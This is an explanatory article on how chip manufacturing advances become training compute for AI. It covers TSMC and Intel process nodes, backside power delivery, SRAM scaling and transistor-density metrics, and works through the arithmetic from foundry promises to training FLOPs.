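# How advances in chip manufacturing become computing power for training AI

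## From a silicon wafer to a training run

Training a large AI model takes a great deal of arithmetic, almost all of it multiplication and addition. A model has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training run passes text or other data through them in batches, correcting the parameters a little each time. Thousands of specialized processors share this work, and the total number of operations they perform is the run's *training compute*.

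Every few years a *foundry*, a company that manufactures chips designed by others, introduces a new process that puts smaller or faster switches on the same area of silicon. Before a training run can benefit, a second company has to design a processor around the new process, others have to join the processor to memory and build it into servers, and someone has to keep thousands of those processors busy for weeks. Each of these steps can increase or reduce the gain from the new process.

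### The path of one processor

A chip begins as a *wafer*, a thin disc of very pure silicon. The foundry builds *transistors*, microscopic electrical switches, on the wafer's surface. A handful of transistors wired together can add two binary digits, and a few thousand can multiply two numbers. The foundry prints the pattern of switches and wires with light, one layer at a time, and then cuts the wafer into rectangles called *dies*. Each generation of this manufacturing technology is called a *process node*. The foundry sells it under a name such as N3 or "3-nanometer", but these names no longer correspond to a physical length.

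NVIDIA's Rubin is a current example of a chip made from such dies. It is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of chip first developed for video games and now used largely for AI. NVIDIA designs Rubin, and TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, manufactures it. The design work depends on software from firms such as Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, and Wccftech's *Demystifying the AI chip supply chain* starts its account of the industry there. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI hardware and training runs, estimates that TSMC does about 90% of the world's manufacturing on the most advanced nodes. According to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, TSMC makes Rubin on a 3-nanometer process, and each GPU consists of two dies with a total of 336 billion transistors.

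These dies do calculations but can store very little data, so the model's parameters are kept in *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacks of memory dies placed beside the processor. HBM is made in other factories. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) lists SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron as its producers. A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM.

The *package* is the housing that holds the processor and memory dies together, protects them and connects them to a circuit board. TSMC's packaging method for leading AI chips is CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. The processor dies and memory stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin sheet of silicon that carries only wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. The interposer sits on the substrate, a small circuit board with very fine wiring. NVIDIA buys substrates from suppliers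 including Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics, and pays two packaging specialists, Amkor and SPIL, to expand alongside TSMC, as Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Expands Partnerships to Boost AI Infrastructure Production* reported in November 2026. In Epoch AI's model of the supply chain, the foundry makes the processor die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and packaging takes place about 8 weeks before shipment.

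Server makers then mount the packages on boards and the boards in racks. ASUS (2026), one of several companies that build Rubin systems, puts 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors (CPUs) into a single liquid-cooled rack. It tests each module and then the full rack before shipping. Fast links inside the rack let the 72 GPUs work almost as one large processor. NVIDIA describes the data center, rather than the single server, as the platform's unit of computing.

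A *cluster* is a set of such racks on a common network. The company that trains a model often does not own the cluster. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month to use NVIDIA chips, according to Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). Google is a partial exception to this division of labour. It designs its own processors, called TPUs, and installs most of them in its own data centers, but it depends on outside companies for manufacturing and memory.

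### Operations, number formats and ratings

The usual unit of computing work is the *floating-point operation*, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in floating-point form, a binary version of scientific notation. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures computing speed. Processors usually multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total in a single step, which chip makers count as two operations. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database, does the same. A source that counts the step as one operation will report half the compute for the same run.

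A chip's speed depends on the *number format*, meaning how many bits represent each number. BF16 uses 16 bits and FP8 uses 8. Using fewer bits makes each number less precise, but it also shrinks the circuit that multiplies the numbers and reduces the amount of data that has to move. NVIDIA said in 2022 that on the H100, the GPU two generations before Rubin, FP8 is twice as fast as a 16-bit format and needs half the storage.

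Some ratings also assume *sparsity*. If half the numbers in a block are zero, in a pattern that the hardware recognizes, the chip can skip multiplying by them. A *sparse* rating includes the skipped operations, while a *dense* rating counts only the operations the chip performs. NVIDIA's preliminary figures for the H100, in trillions of operations per second, were as follows.

| Number format | Dense rating | Sparse rating |
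|---|---|---|
| TF32 (a reduced form of 32-bit) | 500 | 1,000 |
| BF16 (16-bit) | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| FP8 (8-bit) | 2,000 | 4,000 |

These numbers all describe the same silicon, yet the largest is eight times the smallest. The dense column is the relevant one for training. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* treats sparse ratings as relevant only to inference, the running of a finished model. The choice of row has become more important since that paper was published. NVIDIA rates Rubin at 4,000 trillion operations per second in BF16 but at 35,000 trillion for training in NVFP4, its own 4-bit format.

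### The training-compute identity

Four quantities fix the compute of a training run:

**training compute = number of chips × peak rate per chip × utilization × time**

The *peak rate* is the speed the chip would reach in the run's number format if all its arithmetic units were always busy. *Utilization* is the share of that peak the run achieves. It is typically 30–50% for large distributed runs, mainly because processors wait for data from memory or from one another.

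Epoch AI uses the identity to estimate total operations for training runs whose developers have not published them. OpenAI reported that its image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning 2,500 days of work for a single V100, an older NVIDIA chip. The V100 has a peak of 125 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format. At 30% utilization, and with 86,400 seconds in a day, 2,500 V100-days comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ operations. Epoch AI took the chip-days from OpenAI but assumed the format and the utilization, and an error in the peak speed or utilization would change the estimate proportionally.

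Round numbers closer to a modern run make the scale easier to see. Take 10,000 chips with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly an H100 in BF16, and run them at 40% utilization for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations

That is close to the total for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, which Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* puts at around 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The GPT-4 figure is rough because it rests on secondhand reports of the hardware and the duration. The first model in Epoch AI's data with an estimate above 10²⁶ was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. Totals have not risen with every model since. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*,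 a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

A cluster of 10,000 such chips is small by current standards. The largest data center listed in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100s. If 40% utilization held at that size, which is far from certain, Colossus 2 could finish the 90-day run in about 14 hours.

Operations can also be counted without knowing anything about the hardware. An ordinary dense model, which uses every parameter to process every token (a word or piece of a word), needs about two operations per parameter to process one token. Working out the corrections takes about four more, so the total is about 6 × parameters × tokens. By that rule, 3 × 10²⁵ operations would train a model with 400 billion parameters on roughly 13 trillion tokens. Epoch AI prefers this count when it knows enough about the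 model, because it doesn't require a guess about utilization. Where both the model and the hardware are public, dividing this count by the cluster's peak capacity over the run gives the utilization.

Because the identity is a product, a loss in one factor can cancel a gain in another. If a new process raised the clock speed of the chips in the example by 10% and changed nothing else, the run would finish in 82 days instead of 90. But if utilization also fell from 40% to a little over 36%, perhaps because memory could not supply data fast enough for the faster processor, the run would still take 90 days.

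### What sets the peak rate

The peak rate breaks down further:

**peak rate = arithmetic units × operations per unit per clock cycle × clock frequency**

The clock is a regular electrical pulse that keeps the circuits in step. At 1 gigahertz (GHz), it pulses a billion times a second. The units that matter in the H100 are *tensor cores*, circuits that multiply small grids of numbers, or matrices, and add up the results. The H100 has 528 tensor cores, four in each of its 132 processing blocks.

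NVIDIA publishes few details of what a tensor core does in one cycle, so *How to Think About GPUs*, a chapter of an online textbook on large-scale training, works backwards from the rated speed of 990 trillion operations per second. Dividing by the number of tensor cores and by a clock of 1.76 GHz gives a little over 1,000 operations per cycle. The chapter takes the true figure to be about 1,024, which is what it costs to multiply two 8-by-8 matrices, and calls this a guess. The arithmetic supports the guess if the clock is slightly faster:

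528 × 1,024 × 1.83 × 10⁹ ≈ 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second

The speed of Google's processors can be broken down by core in the same way. According to *How to Think About TPUs*, from the same textbook, each core of a TPU v5p can do 2.5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in BF16, and the whole chip can do twice that.

This breakdown lets us ask which part of a new chip's speed came from the foundry. NVIDIA gives figures for comparing the A100, which TSMC made on its 7-nanometer process, with the H100, made on the newer 4N process. The H100 has 22% more processing blocks, and each block does twice as much work per cycle in the same number format. The FP8 format, which the A100 lacked, doubles the rate again, and the clock runs about 1.3 times as fast. Multiplied together, these gains come to a factor of roughly six.

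NVIDIA credits the 4N process with the higher frequency, the additional blocks and better performance per watt. The first two together account for a gain of about 1.6 times. The doubling of work per block came from both manufacturing and design. The denser process supplied the transistors for larger tensor cores, but NVIDIA's engineers chose to use them there and not for, say, more on-chip memory. The last doubling came from the switch to 8-bit numbers, which helps only developers who can train in 8 bits without harming the model. For a run that stays in BF16, the gain is 3.2 times, not six.

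So a new process can directly change how many units fit on a die and how fast they switch. It can also change the energy each operation takes, which is not in the formula. Energy matters because a chip can shed only so much heat. The H100's limit is 700 watts, and at 10¹⁵ operations per second that leaves at most 0.7 trillionths of a joule per operation, including the energy used by everything else in the package. If a process cut the energy per operation by 30%, the chip could in principle do 1.4 times as many operations per second within the same 700 watts. The real gain would be smaller, because part of that power goes to the memory stacks, which the foundry's new process does not change.

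Energy per operation also affects how many chips a data center can run, since its electricity supply is fixed. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's power by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server, and by another 1.08 for cooling and other losses in the building. With those multipliers, the 10,000 chips in the example, at 700 watts each, would need close to 14 megawatts.

The remaining factors lie mostly outside the foundry's process. The developer decides how long to train, and utilization depends on memory, networks and software. The number of chips depends on money, electricity and parts unrelated to the processor's node. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used about 12% of the world's output of advanced processor dies but more than 90% of its HBM and CoWoS packaging. Supply of these parts may also be limiting Rubin. NVIDIA said volume shipments began in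 the third quarter of 2026, but 世界新聞網's *後黃仁勳時代 Nvidia VR傳延後放量*, a November report in a Chinese-language newspaper, cited industry talk that a shortage of the newest HBM had pushed the main increase in production into the first half of 2027.

Most public figures about these factors come from companies with something to sell. Foundries compare a new process with its predecessor, stating how much faster a circuit runs at the same power, how much less power it needs at the same speed, and how many more transistors fit in the same area. Chip designers make claims about a chip or a whole system, often combining several factors in one number. NVIDIA, for instance, claims that a Rubin rack can train certain large models with a quarter of the GPUs that its previous generation, Blackwell, would need. Rubin's peak rate for training in NVFP4 is 3.5 times Blackwell's. If the training time is the same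 in both cases, the rest of the fourfold reduction has to come from higher utilization or from a difference in how the two systems run the job.

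## How a new process improves transistors, and what foundries promise

A chip uses most of its energy moving electric charge. Whenever a wire inside it goes from low voltage to high, charge flows onto the wire, and when the wire returns to low, the charge drains away. *Capacitance* is the amount of charge the wire takes up per volt. The power a circuit spends on this switching is roughly:

**power ≈ activity × capacitance × voltage² × frequency**

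*Activity* is the share of the circuit that switches in a typical clock cycle. Voltage is squared because a higher voltage puts more charge on each wire and gives each unit of charge more energy. Lowering the supply from 1.0 to 0.9 volts therefore cuts switching power by 19% if nothing else changes. Slowing the clock reduces power but not the energy per operation, because at half the frequency a chip draws half the power but takes twice as long to do the same calculation. To lower the energy per operation, a new process has to reduce capacitance or let the circuit work at a lower voltage.

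### Dennard scaling and its end

For about three decades, chip makers did both at once. In 1974 Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, and his colleagues described what happens if a transistor's dimensions and its supply voltage all shrink by the same factor. If that factor is 1.4, the transistor's capacitance falls by a factor of 1.4 and the square of the voltage falls by a factor of about 2, so each switching event takes about 2.7 times less energy. The smaller transistor can also switch 1.4 times as often, so it uses half the power of the old one. A chip of the same area then has twice as many transistors, runs 1.4 times as fast and draws the same power as before. Engineers call this pattern *Dennard scaling*.

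It broke down in the mid-2000s, when voltage stopped falling. A transistor turns on above a certain *threshold voltage*, but a little current leaks through even when it is off, and the leakage grows exponentially as designers lower the threshold. VLSI Symposium's *Technical Highlights from the 2026 Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits* (2026), a preview of an annual chip conference, describes experimental IBM transistors whose current changes tenfold for every 70 millivolts of input voltage. Ordinary transistors at room temperature need at least about 60 millivolts for the same change. If a designer lowers the threshold of one of the IBM transistors by 70 millivolts, it leaks ten times as much current when off. Across billions of transistors, that leakage soon wastes more power than the lower voltage saves.

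Transistors switch slowly unless the supply voltage stays well above the threshold, so the supply voltage stopped falling too. By then it had dropped from 5 volts to little more than 1, and it has changed little since. Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 18A process technology* gives Intel's figures for 18A, the company's newest process in mass production, at 0.75 and 1.1 volts.

If the voltage stays fixed, the same shrink increases power use. Twice as many transistors, each with its capacitance reduced by a factor of 1.4, draw 1.4 times the power at the same clock speed, and twice the power if the clock speed also rises by a factor of 1.4. Cooling limits how much power a chip can draw. This limit is tight for AI processors because most of their arithmetic units switch at once during a large matrix multiplication, so their designers are constrained by power as well as area. If a process doubled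 density but left the energy per operation unchanged, a designer could fit twice as many multipliers on the die but could run only half of them at full speed within the old power limit.

### From fins to nanosheets

In a transistor, a *gate* controls the current that flows through a *channel* between two contacts, the *source* and the *drain*. Older transistors had a flat channel with the gate on top. Since the early 2010s, chip makers have shaped the channel as a thin upright fin, so the gate covers three of its sides. The newest processes replace the fin with a stack of thin horizontal sheets, and the gate surrounds each sheet. These are called *gate-all-around* or *nanosheet* transistors, and Intel calls its version RibbonFET. Samsung made the change with its 3-nanometer process, TSMC with N2 and Intel with 18A.

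A gate that touches the channel on all sides shuts off the current more completely, so designers can lower the threshold voltage, and with it the supply voltage, without increasing leakage. Sheets are also easier to adjust than fins. A designer can make a fin transistor stronger only by adding a whole fin, whereas a sheet can have almost any width. Designers can therefore use wide sheets where the circuit has to be fast and narrow ones where it should save power.

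The power saving from a new process depends on the voltage. Nenni's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* reproduces the conference summary of TSMC's N2 paper, which compares N2 with N3E, TSMC's main 3-nanometer process. N2's densest logic cells were 14–15% faster at the same power across the whole voltage range. At the same speed, they used 35% less power at high voltage but only 24% less at low voltage. TSMC usually quotes a 30% saving, but a processor that runs at low voltage to save energy would come closer to 24%.

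Intel found its largest gain at low voltage. In Semiconductor Engineering's *VLSI 2026* (2026), the company reported that at around 0.5 volts, CPU cores with gate-all-around transistors ran at about 30% higher frequency than cores with fin transistors. The newer cores also received their power from the back of the wafer, so the change in transistors accounts for only part of the difference.

In a later generation, foundries may stack the two types of transistor that logic circuits need, one on top of the other. Samsung's paper for the 2026 VLSI conference describes a working version with three sheets in each transistor. But *Intel 18A Details & Cost, Future of DRAM 4F2 vs 3D* (Patel, Koch and Wong, 2025) estimated that high-volume production was about a decade away. Until then, foundries have to get most of their gains by improving their existing nanosheets, the wiring around them and the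 circuit layout.

### Power from the back of the wafer

Until recently, all of a chip's wiring sat on the front of the wafer, in a dozen or more layers above the transistors. Current entered at the top and flowed down through thinner and thinner wires, which took up space that signal wires also needed. Thin wires have high resistance, so some of the voltage is lost on the way, and the voltage dips most when many transistors switch together. Engineers call such a dip *droop*. The designer has to set the supply voltage high enough for the circuit to work during the worst droop, so the chip spends nearly all its time at a higher voltage than it needs.

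*Backside power delivery* moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer, leaving the front for signals. After building the transistors, the foundry bonds the wafer face down to a second wafer, thins the silicon until the transistors are almost exposed, and builds thick power wires on the back. AnandTech's *TSMC's 1.6nm Technology Announced for Late 2026* compared two of these designs. Intel's PowerVia brings power to the contact of a cell or transistor. TSMC's Super Power Rail connects directly to each transistor's source and drain, which saves more area but is harder and more expensive to make. Intel plans its own direct connection, PowerDirect, for its next process, 14A, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A moves closer to production as PDK 0.9 becomes available*.

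Intel's test of PowerVia gives the cleanest measurement of the benefit because it used Intel 4, an older process with fin transistors. *Intel PowerVia Technology* (2023) compared a small CPU core with a similar design that had its power wiring on the front. With PowerVia, voltage droop was more than 30% lower and the core ran at a 6% higher frequency.

Intel's measurements on 18A, presented in June 2026, are close to that. Peak droop was under 10 millivolts, compared with more than 90 on Intel 3, an earlier process with frontside power. Intel reported 5–6% higher frequency or up to 15% lower power, and the circuit blocks took up about 11% less area. The power figure is physically plausible. If a chip with a 1-volt supply no longer needed to hold 80 millivolts in reserve, it could run at 0.92 volts, and by the switching formula its power would fall by 15%. All these results are Intel's own,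 but two tests three years apart, on different transistors, gave nearly the same gain in frequency.

TSMC promises somewhat more for A16, its first process with Super Power Rail. It says A16 will be 8–10% faster than N2P, an improved N2, or use 15–20% less power. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC 1.6nm update*, A16's transistors and cell layouts closely resemble N2's, so most of this gain should come from the power wiring. Some may come from the transistors, since TSMC's conference paper describes them as enhanced.

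Sources differ on the conditions for the speed gain. The VLSI Symposium preview gives the gain at the same power, but *TSMC's A16 '1.6nm' Node Promises 10% Speed Boost or 20% Power Cut* (Mujtaba, 2026) quotes TSMC as giving it at the same supply voltage. The same-voltage promise is weaker, because a faster clock then raises power in proportion unless capacitance falls.

Ken Wang, a TSMC director, told chip designers that moving the wires would require them to redesign the power network. They would also have to deal with hot spots, he said, because a layer of wiring now lies between the transistors and the cooler. Intel says that materials in 18A-P, an improved version of its 18A process, lower the thermal resistance of the whole stack by 20–40% when designers also use newer design software.

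These costs are easier to justify for AI processors than for phones. *IEDM 2025* (Jones, 2025), an analysis for TechInsights, a firm that takes finished chips apart, reports that makers of high-performance chips wanted backside power but phone customers did not want to pay for it. So TSMC sells both kinds. N2, A14 and A13 keep the power wiring on the front, and A16 and A12 move it to the back.

### Tuning cells and process together

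Engineers build a processor with billions of transistors out of *standard cells*, ready-made blocks of a few transistors that the foundry has designed for its process. Some cells are fast but use more power, and others are slower and use less. Every signal has to get through its chain of cells before the next clock pulse, so the slowest chain limits the clock speed of the whole circuit. Using fast cells in the slowest chains and low-power cells everywhere else gives a better balance of speed and power than using one type throughout. TSMC calls its system for mixing cells NanoFlex, and the version for A14 NanoFlex Pro. The foundry also adjusts the process to suit the cells, for instance by changing the lowest layer of wiring. The industry calls this joint development of cells and process *design-technology co-optimization*.

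Such tuning can improve a process without a new generation of transistor. TSMC (2026) announced N2U, a further development of N2P that is 3–4% faster than N2P or uses 8–10% less power, and fits 2–3% more logic in the same area.

The choice of cells can also inflate a comparison between processes. According to TSMC's November 2026 figures, reported in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (2026), A14 with NanoFlex Pro is 50% more energy-efficient than plain N2P. But NanoFlex alone makes N2P 12% more efficient. Compared with N2P plus NanoFlex, A14 needs 23% less power at the same speed, or 30% more operations per joule. Together, the two gains come to 46% (1.30 × 1.12), close to the reported 50%. A customer who already uses NanoFlex on N2P can therefore expect a gain of about 30% from moving to A14, rather than 50%.

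### Why on-chip memory shrinks more slowly

A processor keeps the numbers it is about to use in SRAM, fast memory on the same die. An SRAM *bit cell* normally has six transistors and stores one bit. Logic circuits shrank partly because foundries found ways to use fewer fins per transistor. The densest SRAM cells already used one fin per transistor, so they could not shrink this way. Very small transistors also vary more from one to the next, and the six in a cell must stay balanced for the cell to hold its bit reliably at low voltage.

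The split between logic and memory was visible by N5, TSMC's 5-nanometer process, and became severe with N3E.

| TSMC process | Densest bit cell (µm²) | SRAM density gain | Logic density gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5, over N7 | 0.021 | 1.35× | 1.84× |
| N3E, over N5 | 0.021 | 1.06× | about 1.6× |
| N2, over N3E | 0.021 | 1.11× | over 1.15× for a whole chip |
| A14, over N2 | — | 1.28× | 1.23× |

The N5 gains come from SemiWiki, and the N3E cell and logic figures come from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 3nm Node*. The later SRAM gains come from Hardwareluxx's *TSMC nennt Details zu A14-Fertigung im Vergleich zu N2P*, a German report on a TSMC workshop. The original N3's SRAM cell was slightly smaller, at 0.0199 µm², but TSMC went back to 0.021 µm² for N3E.

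Many articles give N2's SRAM cell size as 0.0175 µm². Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* published that number before TSMC presented its N2 paper in December 2024, and Jones found no cell size in the paper when it came out. Two months later, a separate TSMC paper on N2's memory (abstract in TSMC's *Memory*) gave the size as 0.021 µm², the same as TSMC had reported for N5 in 2019. The smaller number may have been calculated from memory density. N2 holds about 1.2 times as many bits per square millimeter as the commonly cited figure for N3E, and 0.021 divided by 1.2 is 0.0175. A commenter on Nenni's post suspected this at the time.

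N2's memory is denser because TSMC shrank the circuits around the cells. N2 fits 38.1 million bits in a square millimeter, and at 0.021 µm² per bit, the cells cover 80% of the memory's area. On N7, by Jones's figures, the cells covered 67.5%, and the circuits that read and write them took up the rest. Lapedus's *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* explains that nanosheets leak so little when off that twice as many cells can share one *bit line*, the wire that carries data in and out of a column. The longer columns need fewer surrounding circuits.

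That method is nearing its limit, because the cells can't cover more than the whole area. Hardwareluxx reported about 48 million bits per square millimeter for A14. Cells of 0.021 µm² would not fit at that density even if they filled the whole area, so A14 must have a smaller cell.

Intel's SRAM cell shrank from 0.024 µm² to 0.021 µm² with the 18A process, matching the size of the cell TSMC had been using since N5. Patel and colleagues attributed the reduction to replacing two fins with one stack of wide sheets, a gain that a foundry can make only once.

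Slow progress in memory holds back the density of the whole chip. TSMC's "chip density" assumes a die that is 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog circuits, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils 1.4nm technology* (2025). Suppose a designer moved such a die from N5 to N3E and the analog part did not shrink at all. With logic 1.6 times as dense and SRAM 1.06 times, the new area would be

0.50 ÷ 1.6 + 0.30 ÷ 1.06 + 0.20 ≈ 0.80

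of the old one. A 60% gain in logic density becomes a gain of about 26% for the chip. A processor with a larger share of SRAM would gain less.

### Promised gains, and why they do not add up

TSMC promises that a process such as N2 will give a chip either 10–15% more speed or 25–30% less power, or a compromise between them. Better transistors reach the old clock frequency at a lower voltage, which saves power. A designer who wants speed instead raises the voltage and the clock until power returns to its old level. Because power grows with frequency and with the square of voltage, a small rise in speed cancels a large power saving. By TSMC's figures, power rises with roughly the square to the cube of speed.

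TSMC offers either 15% more speed at the same power, which gives 1.15 times as many operations per joule, or 30% less power at the same speed, which gives 1.43 times as many. No chip will get both gains in full, which would give 1.64 times as many.

Foundries also tend to announce the top of the range first. In April, TSMC (2025) introduced A14 with "up to" 15% more speed or 30% less power. In August, *Proliferating AI Advancements*, by Keller (2025), the head of TSMC North America, gave ranges of 10–15% more speed or 25–30% less power. Intel's numbers for 14A are development targets, not results from finished chips, as International Business Times' *Intel Says 14A Chip Defect Reduction Is Its Best Progress* (2026) pointed out.

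| Process | Compared with | Speed at same power | *or* power at same speed | Density | Mass production | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N2 | N3E | +10–15% | −25–30% | over 1.15× (chip) | late 2025 | Nenni |
| TSMC N2U | N2P | +3–4% | −8–10% | 1.02–1.03× (logic) | 2028 | TSMC |
| TSMC A16 | N2P | +8–10% (at same voltage, in TSMC's wording) | −15–20% | 1.07–1.10× (chip) | late 2026 | Tom's Hardware |
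| TSMC A14 | N2 | +10–15% | −25–30% | about 1.2× (chip) | 2028 | Keller |
| TSMC A13 | A14 | — | about −5% | 1.06× | 2029 | Tom's Hardware |
| TSMC A12 | A14 | — | — | — | 2029 | TSMC |
| Intel 18A | Intel 3 | over +15% | −36–38% | 1.3× | late 2025 | Wccftech, Tom's Hardware |
| Intel 14A | 18A | +15–20% | −25–35% | up to 1.3× | 2028 | International Business Times |
| Samsung 2 nm | Samsung 3 nm | — | −25% | — | — | Jones |

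The rows use different baselines, so they cannot be used to rank the foundries. Intel's 25–35% gain for 14A is relative to its own 18A. Tom's Hardware's *Intel expects 14A to be 'within 5%' the performance of TSMC's A14* reports that an Intel executive who compared 14A directly with A14 said only that their performance would be "within 5%", without saying which would be ahead.

Intel's most prominent figure for 18A is 25% more speed than Intel 3 at the same voltage, 1.1 volts. At the same power, the gain is a little over 15%, and this figure matters more for a processor that already runs at its power limit.

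The gain also depends on the circuit tested. TSMC measured A16, and Intel measured 18A-P, on parts of a general-purpose CPU core designed by Arm. A large grid of multipliers has different wiring and switches more of its transistors at once, so its gain could be larger or smaller.

Jones found a further discrepancy, in a graph from an early version of TSMC's N2 paper. The graph, which TSMC dropped from the final version, showed power efficiency rising 55% from 3 to 2 nanometers, while TSMC had announced a 30% improvement. Part of the difference comes from the units, because 30% less power means 43% more operations per joule. One possible explanation for the rest, though only a guess, is better use of cells, since NanoFlex adds 12% on N2P.

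### Two generations together

Power savings from successive processes multiply. If TSMC keeps its promises, N2 needs 70–75% of N3E's power for the same work, and A14 needs 70–75% of N2's. Operations per joule then rise by

- 1 ÷ (0.75 × 0.75) ≈ 1.8 times at the low end
- 1 ÷ (0.70 × 0.70) ≈ 2.0 times at the high end

TSMC began mass production of N3E in late 2023 and plans to start producing A14 in the second half of 2028. Over those five years, the gain in energy efficiency averages 12–15% a year. Under Dennard scaling, a single generation cut the energy of each switching event by a factor of 2.7.

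A designer who took the speed gain both times would end up with chips 21–32% faster at the same power, or 4–6% a year.

TSMC's earlier estimate was that A14 would use 25–30% less power than N2. Its newer figure is 23%, but this is relative to N2P, an improved version of N2. TSMC's *Logic*, a collection of the company's research abstracts, describes N2P as 5% faster than N2. If power rises with the square of speed, that speed gain is equivalent to a power saving of about 9%. Combined with the 23%, this gives A14 a saving of 30% over N2, at the top of the earlier range.

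Backside power raises the total efficiency gain. According to Hardwareluxx, TSMC expects the energy efficiency of logic cells for high-performance chips to improve 2.3-fold from N3P, a refined N3E, to A12. If Super Power Rail, TSMC's version of backside power, saves as much on A12 as the company promises for A16, the calculation above gives a 2.1- to 2.6-fold improvement, so TSMC's figure is consistent with its separate promises. The 2.3-fold figure also includes improvements in circuit design, which are not strictly the foundry's work.

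By the same method, Intel's two steps from Intel 3 to 14A give 2.1–2.5 times the operations per joule in about four years, or 20–25% a year. Intel expects 14A to perform about as well as A14, so its faster rate probably reflects a weaker starting point.

These gains are all for logic at an unchanged clock speed. To turn them into more computing within the same power limit, a designer needs 1.8–2.0 times as many arithmetic units as on N3E. But the chip density gains TSMC promises for N2 and A14 combine to only about 1.4 times, so the larger circuit would need roughly 30–50% more area. The designer could instead keep the area fixed and raise the voltage and clock speed, but this loses part of the energy savings.

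## Node names, density figures and what finished chips show

The figures for density gains in that calculation come from TSMC, which usually states logic density as a ratio between one process and another. To check such a ratio, an outsider needs a measure that works on any company's chips. Decades ago, the number in a node's name was nearly such a measure.

### From gate length to product name

Until the mid-1990s, a node's name matched both the length of a transistor's gate and the *metal half-pitch*, which is half the distance from the start of one wire to the start of the next. Each generation shrank these dimensions by about 30%, which halved the area of a transistor, as Moore explains in *The Node Is Nonsense*.

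Chip makers then began to shrink the gate more quickly than the rest of the transistor, because a transistor with a shorter gate switches faster. Transistors on the 130-nanometer node had 70-nanometer gates. Later the gate almost stopped shrinking, but the numbers in the node names kept falling. Intel's 22-nanometer process of 2011 had 26-nanometer gates, a 40-nanometer half-pitch and fins 8 nanometers wide. Paolo Gargini, a former Intel engineer who leads an industry roadmap for the engineering society IEEE, told Moore that by then the node number had "absolutely no meaning".

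Node names do not match across companies either. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* points out that TSMC, Intel and Samsung share no standard for the dimensions that set a circuit's area, so "2 nm" can refer to three different geometries.

### Replacements for the node name

The *contacted gate pitch* is the distance from one transistor's gate to the next, and the *metal pitch* is the distance from one wire to the next. Their product is a rough minimum area for a transistor. Gargini proposed naming each process after these two lengths and the number of transistor layers. The 5-nanometer process in the roadmap's forecast would be called G48M36T1, for a gate pitch of 48 nanometers, a metal pitch of 36 nanometers and one layer of transistors.

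The pitches leave out how engineers arrange transistors into circuits. In 2017 Mark Bohr, who directed process integration at Intel, proposed a measure that includes it. He took two standard cells that every foundry offers, one small and one large, and averaged their densities:

**density = 0.6 × (transistors in a NAND gate ÷ its area) + 0.4 × (transistors in a flip-flop ÷ its area)**

A NAND gate is a simple logic circuit with four transistors, and a flip-flop stores one bit between clock pulses. WikiChip describes the figure that combines their densities as the density of a die filled from edge to edge with a realistic mix of small and large cells.

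Only two lengths have to come from the chip itself. Cells sit in rows of equal height, and their width is a whole number of gate pitches. On a recent process, a NAND gate is 3 gate pitches wide. Angstronomics, a website on chip manufacturing, uses Intel's width of 19 pitches for the flip-flop and counts 32 transistors in it. The formula then becomes

(0.6 × 4/3 + 0.4 × 32/19) ÷ (gate pitch × cell height) = 1.474 ÷ (gate pitch × cell height)

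TSMC's N7 leaves a wider gap between neighboring cells, which makes each cell one gate pitch wider and lowers the weighted average number of transistors per gate pitch of cell width from 1.474 to 1.24. Dividing 1.24 by the product of N7's gate pitch (57 nanometers) and cell height (240 nanometers) gives a density of 90.6 million transistors per square millimeter (MTr/mm²).

N6, a later version of N7, is denser because of its layout. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, cut open a phone processor made on N6 and found the same dimensions of 57 and 240 nanometers, but with the narrower gap between cells. That gap raises the density to 107.7 MTr/mm², 19% above N7, a gain that a measure based on pitches alone would miss.

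Intel's formula covers only tightly packed logic. It leaves out analog circuits, the empty space that designers leave around hot spots, and SRAM, which is denser than logic. Arm, whose processor designs many companies license, gave up on single formulas and now takes densities from complete designs. Brian Cline, an engineer there, told Moore that chips differ too much in their ratio of logic to SRAM for one number to describe them all.

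In 2020, H.-S. Philip Wong, a Stanford professor who was also a research executive at TSMC, and his colleagues proposed describing a technology by three densities: logic transistors, main-memory cells, and connections between logic and memory, all per square millimeter. They included the third because the links between processor and memory already limit many computers. Their example was [38M, 383M, 12K]. Moore gives [260M, 200M, 12K], with a logic figure almost seven times as high. Wong's group deliberately did not fix a way to measure logic density, and the method chosen greatly affects the result. If SRAM counts toward logic density, N5 reaches 286 million transistors per square millimeter, which is the six transistors in its SRAM cell divided by the cell's area of 0.021 µm².

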